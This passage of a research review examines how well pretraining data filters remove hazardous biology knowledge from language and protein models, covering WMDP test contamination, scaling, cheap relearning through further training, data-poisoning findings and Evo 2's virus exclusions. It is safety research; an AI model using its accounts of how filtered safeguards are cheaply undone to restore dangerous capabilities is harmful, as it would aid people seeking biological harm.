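O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from labelled papers, including those used to write the WMDP questions, so the filter should work best on the knowledge that WMDP tests. The WMDP team did not publish which question came from which paper, so nobody outside the team can exclude the questions whose source papers helped build the filter. The test is weakest as evidence about hazardous text unlike those papers, which the filter is also most likely to miss.

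Suppose the dangerous text in a corpus is spread evenly over ten subjects, and the examiners wrote questions about six of them. A developer builds a filter from the examiners' reading list, and it removes everything on those six subjects and nothing on the other four. The trained model scores 25%, the same as if the filter had removed all ten subjects, although 40% of the dangerous text is still in the corpus.

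The list used for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is broad enough that it probably catches hazardous biology on subjects that WMDP leaves out. WMDP's biology questions can't confirm this, and they provide no evidence about chemical or nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that it did not try to draw a precise line between acceptable and unacceptable knowledge. It took performance on WMDP as its target, which is reasonable for an experiment on whether filtering can work at all. But a developer who wants to show that a released model is safe needs a test written by people who had no part in building the filter.

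In the Anthropic study too, Chen and colleagues used WMDP questions both to generate their harmful test documents and to test the trained models. They also chose their threshold by comparing trained models, which tends to make the result at that threshold look slightly better than it would in a fresh trial.

Their result can also be read less favourably, because the filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. A developer who takes a low score as evidence that a filter caught enough should also ask whether a score above chance is evidence that it missed too much. General science knowledge might explain the lead that was left, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of missed text.

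### Larger models trained on the same text

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at 550 billion tokens, once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full biology test. That model scored 43% on the hardened questions, while Google's Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, scored 52% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 65%. The team attributes the difference mainly to the other models' much longer training. So although the filtered model learned little from the missed documents, the unfiltered model hadn't learned much from the whole corpus either. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn more from the same missed text.

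Several teams published evidence on this in 2026 that at first seems to favour filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Like Rathi and Radford, they found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. The gap widened for the subjects they had removed and stayed small for everything else.

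A larger filtered model can perform better on the filtered subject than a smaller one, even as it falls further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. Rathi and Radford found that filtered models got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein models when they measured how well each model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins agreed with laboratory results. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071, or 36% as much, when the training data contained no viral proteins. A developer who tests a small filtered model and releases a large one will underestimate what the large one can do.

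Shilov and colleagues are more pessimistic about scale. They point out that a model learns from the harmful text a filter misses just as an unfiltered model would. They also cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a corpus. That research found that the number of examples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. Larger models usually train on more text, so at the same recall their training data would contain more missed documents, but the number needed to affect the model would not rise. On this view, developers need more accurate classifiers as models grow to get the same protection.

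The comparison with poisoning is indirect. An attacker designs examples to have an effect and repeats them, while missed documents hold scattered facts. Rathi and Radford's results are more direct evidence, since their classifiers made mistakes too and the gap still grew. But Roland and colleagues also tried leaving some of the hazardous text unlabelled, and filtering then removed much less of the unwanted capability than their own method did. (Their method, like that of Shilov and colleagues, confines hazardous knowledge to parts of the network that the developer can delete.)

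How well a small model's score predicts a larger model's score therefore depends on how much harmful content the filter missed. Developers use the small model's score because they haven't measured that amount, so they don't have the measurement they would need to justify the prediction.

The largest model in these experiments had only 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they can help with a dangerous task. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which summarises that work, adds that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. If that is right, a large enough model could work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless text, and its score would rise even if the filter had missed nothing.

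### Relearning and supplied text

Developers can also check how much further training a filtered model needs before the missing knowledge returns. If it needs only a little, the model may already have had much of the knowledge. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training on papers about the removed subject, while safeguards added after pretraining usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid those safeguards but did not change the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the filtered models mostly lacked the knowledge, whereas the others had only stopped showing it.

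O'Brien and colleagues caution that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that computing for such a run would cost less than $100 for someone who already has suitable text. Collecting the text could be the harder part, since even the harmless WMDP material was expensive to produce, and O'Brien and colleagues expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

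Resistance also depends on what the researchers measure. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about one billion parameters. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly one three-thousandth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*, their largest filtered model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered one. Much of the difference may come from the measure, because a model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical writing long before it can answer exam questions. Documents the classifier missed could also have helped, since Glarou and Jaggi note that these remained available for ordinary training.

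Slow relearning doesn't prove that information is missing, either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that a model can be made slower to relearn without removing any more data or changing its outputs, so the resistance to relearning in *Deep Ignorance* may not come only from what the filter removed.

All of these tests measure what a model remembers. To test how well models use information in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well. A filtered model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself, so it may be much more capable in use than its test score suggests. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with the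 same search engine could find the papers too, which limits how much the model adds. But the model adds more for someone who needs the papers explained.

Developers of toxicity filters can't use a trained model's test scores in the same way to show what the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues examined two of another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to answer harmful requests, and it was easier to manipulate with a few examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request. Whether a model is polite or rude is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter cleaned its training data.

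### Protein and genome models

Developers can come much closer to knowing what a filter missed in protein research, where filters rely on species labels. In a study published by the UK AI Security Institute on 26 October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of the widely used ESM-2 type on data with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

| Proteins excluded from training | Share of sequences removed |
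|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect organisms with complex cells | 0.26% |
| Proteins from viruses that infect humans | 0.11% |

Even these labels were incomplete, so the team added a few viruses by hand, including three that cause human disease but had no human host on record. Still, readers learn far more from the paper than from any description of a text filter. They know the target, the rule and the number of sequences removed, and can be confident that very few labelled viral proteins got through.

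The selective loss on viral proteins was greater in larger models, but the number of sequences removed poorly predicted the size of this loss. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter excluded 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest, but raised the error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

The effect also depended on the task and model size. For mutations in viral proteins, filtering made a statistically significant difference only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A developer who tested the filter only on smaller models might have concluded that it had no effect on this task.

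The loss was also cheap to reverse. When the team trained the filtered models further on the excluded proteins, the models caught up with the unfiltered ones. Larger models needed more computing, but even at 3 billion parameters this cost between $47 and $79, excluding the cost of finding the sequences, most of which are public. Even without the excluded proteins, the filtered models recovered part of the loss on viral proteins when trained on laboratory data about *non-viral* ones, which the filters had never excluded.

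Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without filtering. The study also measures only how well the models predict, and nobody has yet established how much a better score on these tasks would help someone cause harm.

Developers of released biological models already use such exclusions. The best-known case is Evo 2, a publicly downloadable model trained on DNA. Its developers state that they excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans. For almost any known virus, a biologist can tell from this description whether the exclusion applies, and it does not apply to viruses that infect only bacteria.

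Several groups doubt that the exclusion is a strong barrier. Scale AI, which worked with Princeton University and others on a test called BioRiskEval, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of models like Evo 2 and that common techniques can recover it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such filtering as a way to slow or deter adversaries rather than block them, and warns that language models could help people undo it.

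Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which James Black and colleagues improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by training it further on excluded genomes. Black and colleagues had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much ability the exclusion had removed or how much of it the extra training restored. Maiwald and colleagues could measure both for the ESM-2 models because they had trained an unfiltered model of each size. Readers of Evo 2's description know almost exactly which viruses its developers left out, but they would need the same kind of comparison to learn how that changed the model's abilities.
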